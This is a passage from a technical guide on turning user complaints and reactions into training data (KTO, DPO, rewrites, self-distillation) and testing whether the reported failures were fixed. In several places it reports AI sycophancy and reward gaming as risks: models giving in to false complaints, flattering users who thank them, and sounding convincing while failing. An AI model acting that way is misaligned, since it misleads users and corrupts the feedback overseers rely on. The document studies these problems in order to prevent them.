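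There is less protection against a mistake that many users share. If 60% of the feedback favours one reply and 40% another, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. DPO can end up favouring the minority's choice, but with β at 0.1 this happens only if the original model was more than 58 times as likely to give that reply as the majority's. Teams usually want the model to follow the majority, but this is harmful where most users prefer flattery.

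### Rewrites and preference pairs

A written complaint often contains enough information for a model to rewrite the failed reply. The rewrite and the original then form a preference pair for DPO, which minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

- x is the conversation up to the point where the assistant has to reply.
- y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ the worse one.
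- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability from the frozen original.
- β controls how far the model may drift from the original.
- σ is the same curve as before.

The two logarithms inside the brackets are KTO's r, calculated once for each reply. If training doubles the probability of "How many people are coming?" and halves that of "Catering comes to €1,200.", the bracket equals log 2 − log ½ ≈ 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, as long as the worse reply's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

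*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. GPT-4 looked for messages that met any of nine criteria for satisfaction or nine for dissatisfaction. Its agreement with human experts was moderate for dissatisfaction (kappa 0.50) and better for satisfaction (0.69). For each conversation with such a message, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new reply with that summary in its instructions. The reply that had drawn the complaint became the worse half of the pair. This produced 20,281 examples.

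In a second version, the model being trained wrote both replies and received the summary only for the better one. Small models often failed to follow the summary. Only about half of their supposedly better replies matched what the user wanted, compared with more than 70% of GPT-4's, so the researchers used GPT-4 to remove pairs whose better reply didn't match.

They trained small Phi 3, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the better replies and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback. Its requests come from existing instruction datasets, and GPT-4 chose the better reply to each. GPT-4 wrote the better replies in both datasets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of following instructions.

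| Model | No further training | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement appears without any user feedback, and Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the feedback data than without it. The evidence for using real complaints is stronger when each model wrote its own replies, because WildFeedback was then ahead for all three models, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

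### User profiles and the quality filter

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* adds two things to this recipe, in a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The first is a user profile. A language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that user likes the assistant to respond. The training program puts this profile in the context of every pair from that user. Training on pairs from the person who wanted a vegan pasta recipe would then teach the model to suggest vegan food to people whose profiles mention it, rather than to everyone.

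The other addition is a stricter filter. A reward model is given the profile and scores both replies, and the program discards any rewrite that scores below the original. It also discards pairs in which the original scored very badly or the two scores are far apart, since either can be a sign of an unclear request.

The training data came from 1,268 WildChat users who each had between 3 and 100 conversations. The researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, rewrite all of ChatGPT's replies. This avoided training on another company's output, but it also means that the users were complaining about ChatGPT's original replies, not the ones in the training pairs.

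To test the result, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model compare new replies with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users, taking each user's preferences into account.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Overall win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |
| The same, with the profile in the prompt during the test | 54.9% |

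Ten people, each judging 50 replies, also preferred the model trained on feedback-guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. SFT on the same rewrites did worse than DPO, probably because it never shows the model what to avoid. Variety also helped, since a dataset of the same size from only ten users gave lower win rates.

Without the filter, most of the benefit disappeared. Filtered rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points and scores on standard benchmarks by 17.7, while unfiltered rewrites raised them by 2.5 and 3.3. The filtered gains differ by up to about four points from those in the paper's main results, but that is far smaller than the gap between filtered and unfiltered rewrites. The interaction data included poor requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests.

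The filter could still harm a team working on joint tasks. A reward model without information about the 12 colleagues may score a reply giving €1,200 above one asking a question, as a paid rater would, and the program would then discard the right rewrite. The filter also drops pairs whose rejected reply is shorter than a threshold of 1,878 (the paper gives no unit), on the theory that unclear requests get short answers. The catering reply at turn 2 is one sentence, so the pair would also fail this test. Before relying on a filter, a team should check which of its confirmed cases the filter removes.

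The same method can use reports that give only the location of a mistake. The researchers took 10,000 faulty maths solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, and simulated users who wrote comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Rewrites based on these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users are less reliable than the simulated ones, who always pointed to a step that people had marked as wrong.

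Mistaken feedback does more damage here than a mistaken thumbs-down, because the rewriting model turns it into an explicit target. Suppose the false complaint "You added that up wrong" gets past the checks. The rewriting model will probably produce a different total, and DPO will train the assistant to prefer the wrong total to the correct one. Shi and colleagues' filter might well keep this pair, because it tests whether the new reply gives users what they wanted. Both projects instructed the rewriting model to stay safe whatever the user asked for, but that instruction covers only harmful requests.

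(Anyone implementing RLHI should also note that the paper prints its DPO loss without the minus sign. A program that minimised the printed version would favour the worse reply.)

### Learning directly from the user's next message

Both kinds of rewrite require a model to write a new reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) skip this step in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* with a method called self-distillation. A model can often fix a reply once it has the complaint, so they provide the complaint in advance and measure how the model's word choices change.

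The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a conversation x, the assistant's reply y and the user's next message o.
2. Compute the probability of each token of y given x, as usual.
3. Add o to the prompt, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Train the model, without o, to move towards the second set of probabilities.

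For token number i, the signal is

A_i = log(probability of token i given x and o / probability of token i given x)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens before i. Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the objection in its context and 0.06 with it. Then A = log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". The probability of "YES" itself hardly changes.

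The full objective compares every possible next token, not only the one the assistant wrote:

loss = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )

The sum runs over positions in the reply, and y_<i stands for the tokens before position i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bar over the second π means that the program treats the model's probabilities with hindsight as fixed while it updates the model without hindsight.

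Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 of the conversations in WildFeedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on an equally large random sample of WildChat, which they had not filtered for feedback.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
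| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

Apart from Qwen3-4B's jump on AlpacaEval, the gains are small, and the two Olmo models improved by less than two points on every benchmark. The result with random conversations is still useful because it suggests that the method doesn't need a complaint detector. When the next message was unrelated to the reply, the probabilities barely changed, so the model had little to learn from. SFT on the logged replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. Many of those replies came from older models, and users had often complained about them. The experiments don't include KTO, DPO or rewrites as baselines.

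Self-distillation can also go wrong on other tasks. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested it on maths, coding and science problems. Training on maths raised accuracy on a competition test from 32.7% to 56.4% but lowered performance in science. The paper concludes that self-distillation helps only when the model with hindsight is stable and its tokens are reliable.

The effect of mistaken feedback depends on how the model reacts to the user's message. If the model sticks to a correct sum when the user disputes it, the probabilities hardly change, so the feedback does no harm. If it gives in, training teaches it to give the wrong sum before anyone complains. The method therefore probably amplifies any sycophancy the model already has. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from malicious feedback.

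True feedback poses a less obvious danger when it contains facts the assistant didn't have. Suppose the user had replied to the €1,200 figure with "There are 12 of us, not 40." With this message in the prompt, the model would price the catering at €360. Training would then push it to answer €360 even when users haven't said how many people are coming, which replaces one guess with another. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that use tools. When the hindsight prompt contained later actions that the model could copy, training made the model worse on every benchmark. Including a short reflection on what had gone wrong worked best.

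About a third of those reflections were wrong or empty. SFT on the corrected actions would train the model to imitate actions based on the wrong reflections, whereas in self-distillation a reflection only shifts the probabilities of what the model had already written.

### Combining the verdict with the correction

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on both verdicts and corrections drawn from reactions to its replies. After each turn, a judging model votes on whether the next message shows that the reply was good, bad or neither. Only some messages also contain a usable correction, which the judging model condenses into a short hint. The training loss adds an RL term based on the verdict to a self-distillation term based on the hint.

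The researchers tested this with simulated users who had simple preferences. A student wanted homework without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted feedback of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly phrases. The researchers counted how many sessions it took until a 4-billion-parameter model met a user's preference in its first reply three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
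|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| A memory system, no training (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training on hints alone was slow because hints were rare. Their quality also mattered. In a test with a larger model, training with hints picked at random from the candidates took 16.1 sessions, slightly worse than training on verdicts alone (15.8). Picking the hint that best fitted the model's own likely wording cut this to about 12.5. For a single user, a memory system was as quick as retraining, so a team has little reason to train a model on one person's taste.

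### Assigning blame across turns

All of these methods depend on identifying which reply to change. The default is to attribute the problem to the latest reply, as Liu and colleagues did. The opposite extreme is to score the whole conversation and give every reply the same credit or blame. As *EIBench* (2026) points out, a single final reward can't show which turn helped or hurt. It would penalise the list of cost headings at turn 1 as much as the guess at turn 2.

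The cleanest solution would be to replay the conversation many times from each turn with different replies, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *MICA* (2026) instead combines credit for the immediate response to each turn with credit for everything that follows. The complaint at turn 6 would then count against turn 2, but also against the harmless turns around it.

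Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, combine a score for the whole task with the user's next reaction:

credit for a turn = outcome score + 0.5 × reaction score

The model attempts each task several times with a simulated user. The outcome score compares an attempt's final result with those of the other attempts. The reaction score is +1 when the user confirms something or supplies requested information, 0 when the reaction is vague, and −1 when the user raises a challenge, asks for clarification or changes their mind. The program then compares each reaction score with those at the same point in the other attempts, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

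Suppose the assistant attempts the workshop budget eight times. In two attempts, it asks for the headcount at turn 2 and gets an answer (+1). In the other six, it guesses and the user moves on (counted as 0). The reaction scores are 1.73 for asking and −0.58 for guessing. After halving, asking gains 0.87 and guessing loses 0.29, so the model learns to ask. But if the program counts moving on as approval, all eight attempts get +1 and the difference between asking and guessing disappears.

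This method raised the average success rate across nine sets of customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In a test on the smaller model, shifting the reactions by one turn or randomising them removed the gain, so both their timing and their meaning matter. But most of the gain came from the two telecom sets, where users carry out steps on their own devices. Across the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

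The method doesn't pass later reactions back to earlier turns, so in the original workshop conversation it would attribute the complaint to turn 5 and not to turn 2. The method also requires repeated attempts at the same task, so in practice it needs simulated users. Rewards computed from how a conversation might continue need them too. A team working from logs has to find the responsible turn by checking, as described earlier, then cut the conversation there and train on a better reply.

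### Two pairs from one complaint

The workshop complaint can produce two quite different preference pairs, depending on where the team cuts the conversation.

| | Pair at turn 5 | Pair at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything up to the user's message at turn 5 | Everything up to the question about catering |
| Worse reply | "The total is €3,100." | "Catering comes to €1,200." |
| Better reply | "The total is €1,190." | "How many people are coming?" |
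| Habit it encourages | Giving a lower total than the figures add up to | Asking for a number that the answer depends on |

In the first pair, €1,190 is the right total for this user, but the costs in the context add up to €3,100, and nothing there mentions 12 people. The model can only learn to prefer €1,190 by adding incorrectly or by guessing that the user wants something cheaper. If the next user really does have 40 guests and €5,000, a model trained this way will produce a wrong budget.

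The second pair generalizes better. Someone who asks for the price of a coach without giving the number of passengers should get the same kind of question. To keep the model from asking every time, the team can add pairs in which the request is complete and the direct answer is preferred. If a user asks what catering costs for 25 people at €30 each, "€750" is the better reply and "How many people are coming?" is the worse one.

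Turn 5 can still provide a useful example. A better reply would be: "The total is €3,100, assuming 40 guests. How many are you expecting, and what is your limit?" This teaches the model to state its assumptions, but by then the user has already spent several turns on the wrong plan. The reply at turn 2 could also prevent the €900 hall by asking about the spending limit along with the headcount.

The rewriter may use the complaint to decide what the assistant should have done at a turn, but shouldn't include facts the user revealed only later. A reviewer can check this by reading the rewrite alongside only the conversation up to that turn. The turn-5 pair with €1,190 fails this check, and the turn-2 pair passes.

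### Matching reports to methods

The table applies to reports that have passed the earlier checks. Ratings from a live product and users' edits to an agent's work can also become training data, but they have their own problems.

| Form of report | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply | KTO, with weights that balance good and bad | The model learns what to avoid but not what to do |
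| "That's incorrect", with no correction | KTO, or a rewrite if a reviewer can find the error | The rewrite changes something that was right |
| A comment that locates the mistake | Rewrite and DPO | The user points to the wrong place |
| A correction or a rephrased request | Rewrite and DPO | The rewrite contains facts the assistant couldn't have known |
| A better reply written by the user | SFT, or DPO with the original as the worse reply | The user's text isn't a usable reply as written |
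| A private note about a reply | Rewrite guided by the note, then DPO | The note is too short to guide a rewrite |
| A late complaint traced to an earlier turn | Rewrite at that turn and DPO, with reversed pairs for complete requests | The model asks too many questions |
| Large numbers of follow-up messages, unsorted | Self-distillation | The model learns to give in to false complaints |
| A verdict on the whole conversation | RL, with credit for separate turns where possible | Good turns take the blame for bad ones |
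| One user's taste | A profile or a memory, without retraining | The preference spreads to other users |

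## Testing whether the reported failures were fixed

After training, the workshop team needs to know whether the new model still guesses how many guests are coming. Most of the training experiments described so far lack this kind of test. They report scores on general benchmarks, not on the failures users complained about.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether the content of user feedback helps. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that using what users wrote in their complaints gave mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback works well and that the usual tests don't show its effect.

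### Rewrites against fresh answers

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 conversations containing a complaint from each of two datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the request before each complaint twice, producing a fresh answer from the request alone and a rewrite after also seeing the failed reply and the complaint. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models in the logs, so both versions could beat the original reply for that reason alone. Comparing the rewrite with the fresh answer is therefore the better test of whether seeing the failed reply and the complaint helped.

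A reward model scored all the replies twice, once with the complaint shown to it and once without. The figures show how often the first reply scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite against original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
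| Rewrite against fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The figures are low with the complaint hidden because the reward model then has no particular basis for favouring the requested change. For example, one complaint in the paper is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", and a model that isn't shown this request has little basis for scoring a labelled plot higher. But even when the model was shown the complaint, the rewrite won slightly less than half the time, so by this measure using the complaint was no better than starting again.

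### Training on the two kinds of answer

Liu and colleagues then used SFT to train two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per version. GPT-4 graded the models' responses on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 two-turn questions written by people. WildBench has longer requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them.

| Model and source of complaints | MTBench, fresh answers | MTBench, rewrites | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, rewrites |
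|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MTBench, models trained on rewrites did better than those trained on fresh answers in three of the four settings, with no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, they did worse in all four, and Vicuna fell below the 26.0 it had scored before training. The best WildBench score in every setting came from a control model trained on fresh answers to random requests, though its lead over the model trained on fresh answers to requests where users had complained was statistically significant in only one setting.

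Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks reward different behavior. WildBench requests average 499 tokens, compared with 92 on MTBench, and what the user wants is usually clear. A model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. The model may also have learned things from the rewrites that it shouldn't apply to other people, since no step in the method removed complaints about taste or facts that users revealed only later.

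Neither benchmark shows whether the trained models still made the mistakes users had complained about. For example, Vicuna could have learned to label its axes and still scored lower on WildBench.

### Counting the fixes

Don-Yehiya and colleagues directly measured whether revised answers fixed the failures, but they did not train a model. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users' accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every user's account. Human reviewers checked a sample of the faulty copies and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

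Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error, in the style of a hurried user. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every faulty answer once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 real complaints that had passed their relevance check.

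Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions side by side, this time without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the issue and the other did not, so the judge should always have preferred the one made with feedback.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
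| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 49.2% and 80.8% for Qwen on the planted errors. The gain is over 30 points either way.)

Feedback raised the fix rate in every row. But in side-by-side comparisons over all the real complaints, the judge preferred the revisions made without feedback, by 55.4% to 32.5% for Gemini and 51.8% to 35.0% for Qwen. A team relying on those comparisons would have concluded that the complaints made the answers worse.

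Vague complaints also helped Qwen fix planted errors. Feedback that named the problem without solving it raised the rate of fixes by about 17 points, and feedback like "Nope" raised it by about 10. A bare "wrong" probably helps by making the model recheck its work, but it can also lead the model to check the wrong place. When the planted error was a swapped cause and effect, "wrong" alone lowered Gemini's rate of fixes from 84.8% to 79.6%.

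### Why a judge misses a correction

A model has to notice that an answer is wrong before it can fix it, or before it can judge a corrected version to be better. If it lacks the necessary knowledge or overlooks a reversed condition, it will fail at both tasks. When it acts as the judge, the two answers will look equally correct, and it will choose between them based on something else, such as tone or layout.

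Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same planted error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. Some of this gap may arise because subtle errors are hard for any model to fix or spot. In another test, Qwen judged its own revisions and was right 67.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same cases. A stronger judge helps, but a team whose model is already among the strongest may not have a stronger one to use.

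Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original answers with the faulty copies, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. It made so few mistakes in this test that it must have recognised at least three-quarters of the 205 errors in the first row of the table. But when the competing answers also differed in other ways, it chose the fixed answer in only 54.6% of those 205 cases.

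Style seems to be part of the reason. Revisions made with feedback contained more changes of substance and fewer changes of tone and formatting than those made without it. The researchers also took answers that were still wrong after one revision without feedback and revised them again. The judge preferred a second revision without feedback to one with it by 57.3% to 28.9%. This preference didn't hold in a small test with revisions by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, where the judge chose the only fixed answer 95.2% of the time.

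With real complaints, the judge may also lack facts that only the user has. Even a highly capable judge may then, like a paid rater, score the €1,200 catering quote above a question about numbers.

### What each paper establishes

The result for planted errors is solid because the automatic measure agreed well with human annotators on whether a revision had fixed the error, with a kappa of 0.81 on 94 samples. For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24 on 63 samples. If a user says only "That's incorrect," there may be no clear way to check a revision, because the user hasn't said what a correct answer would contain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore treat the measure as an approximation on real data.

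This weakens the paper's most striking figures. The 34% and 54% results are valid only if the automatic measure correctly identified which revision had fixed the issue. If it was often wrong, some of the judge's apparent errors were correct choices. The gains from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% depend on the same measure.

The reply also leaves part of the earlier result unexplained. Its side-by-side judge was not shown the complaint, which resembles the condition in which Liu and colleagues found win rates of 19% and 9%. In their other condition, the reward model was also given the complaint, and it still slightly preferred the fresh answers.

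Revising an answer with the complaint in view is much easier than learning from the complaint. In the revision experiments, the model had both the faulty answer and the complaint. After training, it has to avoid the same kind of mistake in a new conversation where nobody has complained yet. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they didn't test this.

Liu and colleagues found that training two 7-billion-parameter models on feedback-based rewrites was not reliably better than training them on fresh answers, and gave worse results on long, detailed requests. This is compatible with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' findings that a complaint helps a model correct its current answer and that a judge can miss the correction.

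Training on some complaints and testing for the same kind of failure in others would settle the dispute. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a separate test of their self-distillation method. Simulated users who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries reacted to Qwen3-4B's attempts, and the model learned from those reactions. It beat its untrained version on these preferences more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. Training on feedback can therefore change the behaviour that users object to, at least when the objection is to style. An unstated assumption about guests is harder to detect. Also, a single model, Qwen3-8B, both wrote the simulated users' reactions and judged the results.

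### Replay breakdowns that the model hasn't trained on

The workshop team can run this experiment itself. Before training, it should set aside some confirmed breakdowns, along with everything else from the same users, so that the model can't pass the test by memorizing them. It should also test the model on some breakdowns from after the training period. *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at Huawei. The researchers used failed queries to improve a shopping search assistant, then tested it on 3,000 newer queries against a product catalogue from four weeks later.

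To replay a conversation, the team cuts it just before the reply responsible for the reported failure, as it did to build the training pairs, and has the new model write a reply in its place.

The team also has to rerun the old model, because its replies vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the team replays 200 cases that the old model failed in the log. If the new model gets 120 right and the old model gets 60 right on its second attempt, only the difference of 60, rather than all 120, is evidence of improvement. Running each model several times on each case makes the comparison more reliable.

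A test made up only of known failures can also mispredict whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways for OpenAI to predict how a new model would behave after release. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other replayed a random sample of recent conversations up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The team should therefore replay ordinary conversations as well as testing the known failures.

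Even the random sample gave one forecast that was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools behaved. A team whose assistant searches the web or edits files needs to reproduce those tools carefully.

Replaying one reply also can't show how the rest of the conversation would go. If the new model asks for the headcount, the user's original message at turn 3 no longer fits, so a person or a simulated user has to continue the conversation from there.

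### Check the specific issue

The team should write down what would count as a fix in each case instead of asking a judge which reply is better. At turn 2 of the workshop conversation, the reply passes if it asks how many people are coming, or if it gives a price and clearly states the headcount it assumed.

The judge also needs the facts behind that test. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three LLM judges could see. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. On one collection of claims with source documents, the judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source did better than the best judge without it, despite a price difference of at least tenfold.

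For the workshop, the source is the conversation up to turn 2, the confirmed complaint, and the reviewer's finding that the assistant had assumed 40 guests. The source doesn't have to include everything. In another test, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the whole source.

A reference answer is a poor substitute for a written requirement when several replies would be acceptable. Reference answers helped judges on questions with one correct answer. On news summaries, giving judges the article added precision, but also giving them a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. If the team's reference is "How many people are coming?", a judge may fail an acceptable reply that gives the price per person and asks for the headcount. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also found that judges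 often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they already believe.

People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for both models, especially where the judge finds a fix. If their agreement with the judge is as low as it was on the real complaints above, the team should rewrite the requirements or have people do the judging.

Known judge errors can also go into the estimate, which is the approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The simplest version is:

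true breakdown rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose people find that the judge detects 80% of real breakdowns and wrongly flags 10% of conversations that had none. If it flags 24% of all conversations, the estimated breakdown rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. The team must measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. If the new model's mistakes are better written and the judge misses more of them, breakdowns will seem to have fallen when they haven't.

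### Check for new failures

A model that asks for a headcount in every conversation can pass every replay of the workshop budget. The test set therefore needs cases where the new habit would be wrong and cases on other subjects where it would be right.

| Test case | The reply passes if it |
|---|---|
| Catering price, no headcount given | Asks for the number or states its assumption |
| The same request, but the user said earlier that 12 people are coming | Uses 12 without asking again |
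| Price of a coach, no passenger count given | Asks for the number or states its assumption |
| Catering for 25 people at €30 each | Answers €750 |
| The user wrongly insists that €1,500 covers 40 guests | Politely disagrees |

The second and fourth cases test for unnecessary questions, and the fifth for sycophancy. The coach tests whether the lesson carries over to another task.

Teams can add these cases to a permanent test set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. The new replies can be worded differently, but they must still meet every requirement that earlier replies met.

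Zhou and colleagues required changes to pass such checks before release. Their system learned written guidelines instead of new model weights. It tested each proposed change on the queries it was meant to fix, on other queries it might affect and on a fixed set. It then added the successful changes one at a time and removed any that caused a failure in combination with the others. A team retraining a model can't remove a single learned change so easily, but it can train again without a group of examples it suspects of causing a failure.

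Earlier fixes can also fade. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small shopping agent trained every night on attempts that a separate model had accepted based on users' reactions. For two weeks, in four of five runs, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 it did no better than an agent that had judged its own work, even though its training examples were still mostly correct. The team should therefore keep testing the workshop case after later updates.

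### Compare the models on real users

Replays test a model's replies to conversations that have already happened. To find out whether people have fewer breakdowns with the new model, the team needs to give it to a random group of users and keep the rest on the old one. Assigning models by user instead of by conversation keeps each person on the same model.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of success. In another experiment, Kongsilp used simulated customers who could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed their task. The model that read their reactions interpreted them correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. A new model could likewise lower the complaint rate by sounding more convincing when it fails.

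The team should look at outcomes instead. For the workshop budget, a reviewer could check whether the final plan was for the right number of people and within the limit, and the team could ask the user again after the event. Reviewers shouldn't know which model a conversation came from. Huawei's 14-day test used both kinds of measure. Clicks on results rose 3.17% relative to the old system, while audited bad cases fell 38.9%.

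### How many conversations are needed

Suppose 20% of conversations currently have a breakdown, and the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 18%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of conversations needed for each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

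Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breakdown rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The bracketed term reflects random variation, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates.

For 20% and 18%, this gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

The team therefore needs about 12,000 conversations in total. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number.

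| Fall in the breakdown rate | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 900 |
| 20% to 18% | 6,000 |
| 20% to 19% | 24,600 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,100 |

The last row offers a test that needs fewer conversations. Suppose silent assumptions cause breakdowns in 4% of conversations, and training halves that rate without changing anything else. The overall breakdown rate falls from 20% to 18%, and detecting that drop takes 6,000 conversations per model. Detecting the drop in breakdowns caused by silent assumptions takes 1,100. The team should still track the overall rate, since the narrower count would miss new failures.

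Imperfect judging increases the number of conversations needed. The judge described above detects 80% of breakdowns and wrongly flags 10% of sound conversations, so true breakdown rates of 20% and 18% appear as 24% and 22.6%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, so the team needs about 14,300 conversations per model.

Repeated conversations with the same people also increase the number of conversations needed, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes five and the correlation between them is 0.1, the team needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many, or about 8,450 per model with perfect judging.

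The team should choose the number of conversations in advance and wait until it has collected them all before testing for a difference. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would raise the risk of a false success well above 5%. Even if 6,000 independent conversations per model show no difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4 percentage points.

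## Running the loop in a live product

If the retrained workshop assistant passes its tests, the team releases it and starts collecting reports again. But the new model changes what users write. When the assistant asks for the headcount, users answer with a number, and the old complaint disappears from the log. The loop can also reinforce unwanted behavior. If people thank an assistant for flattering them, a team that trains on thanks will get a more flattering model, which users will thank more often.

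How far this goes depends mainly on the signal the team optimises.

### Training on what users keep

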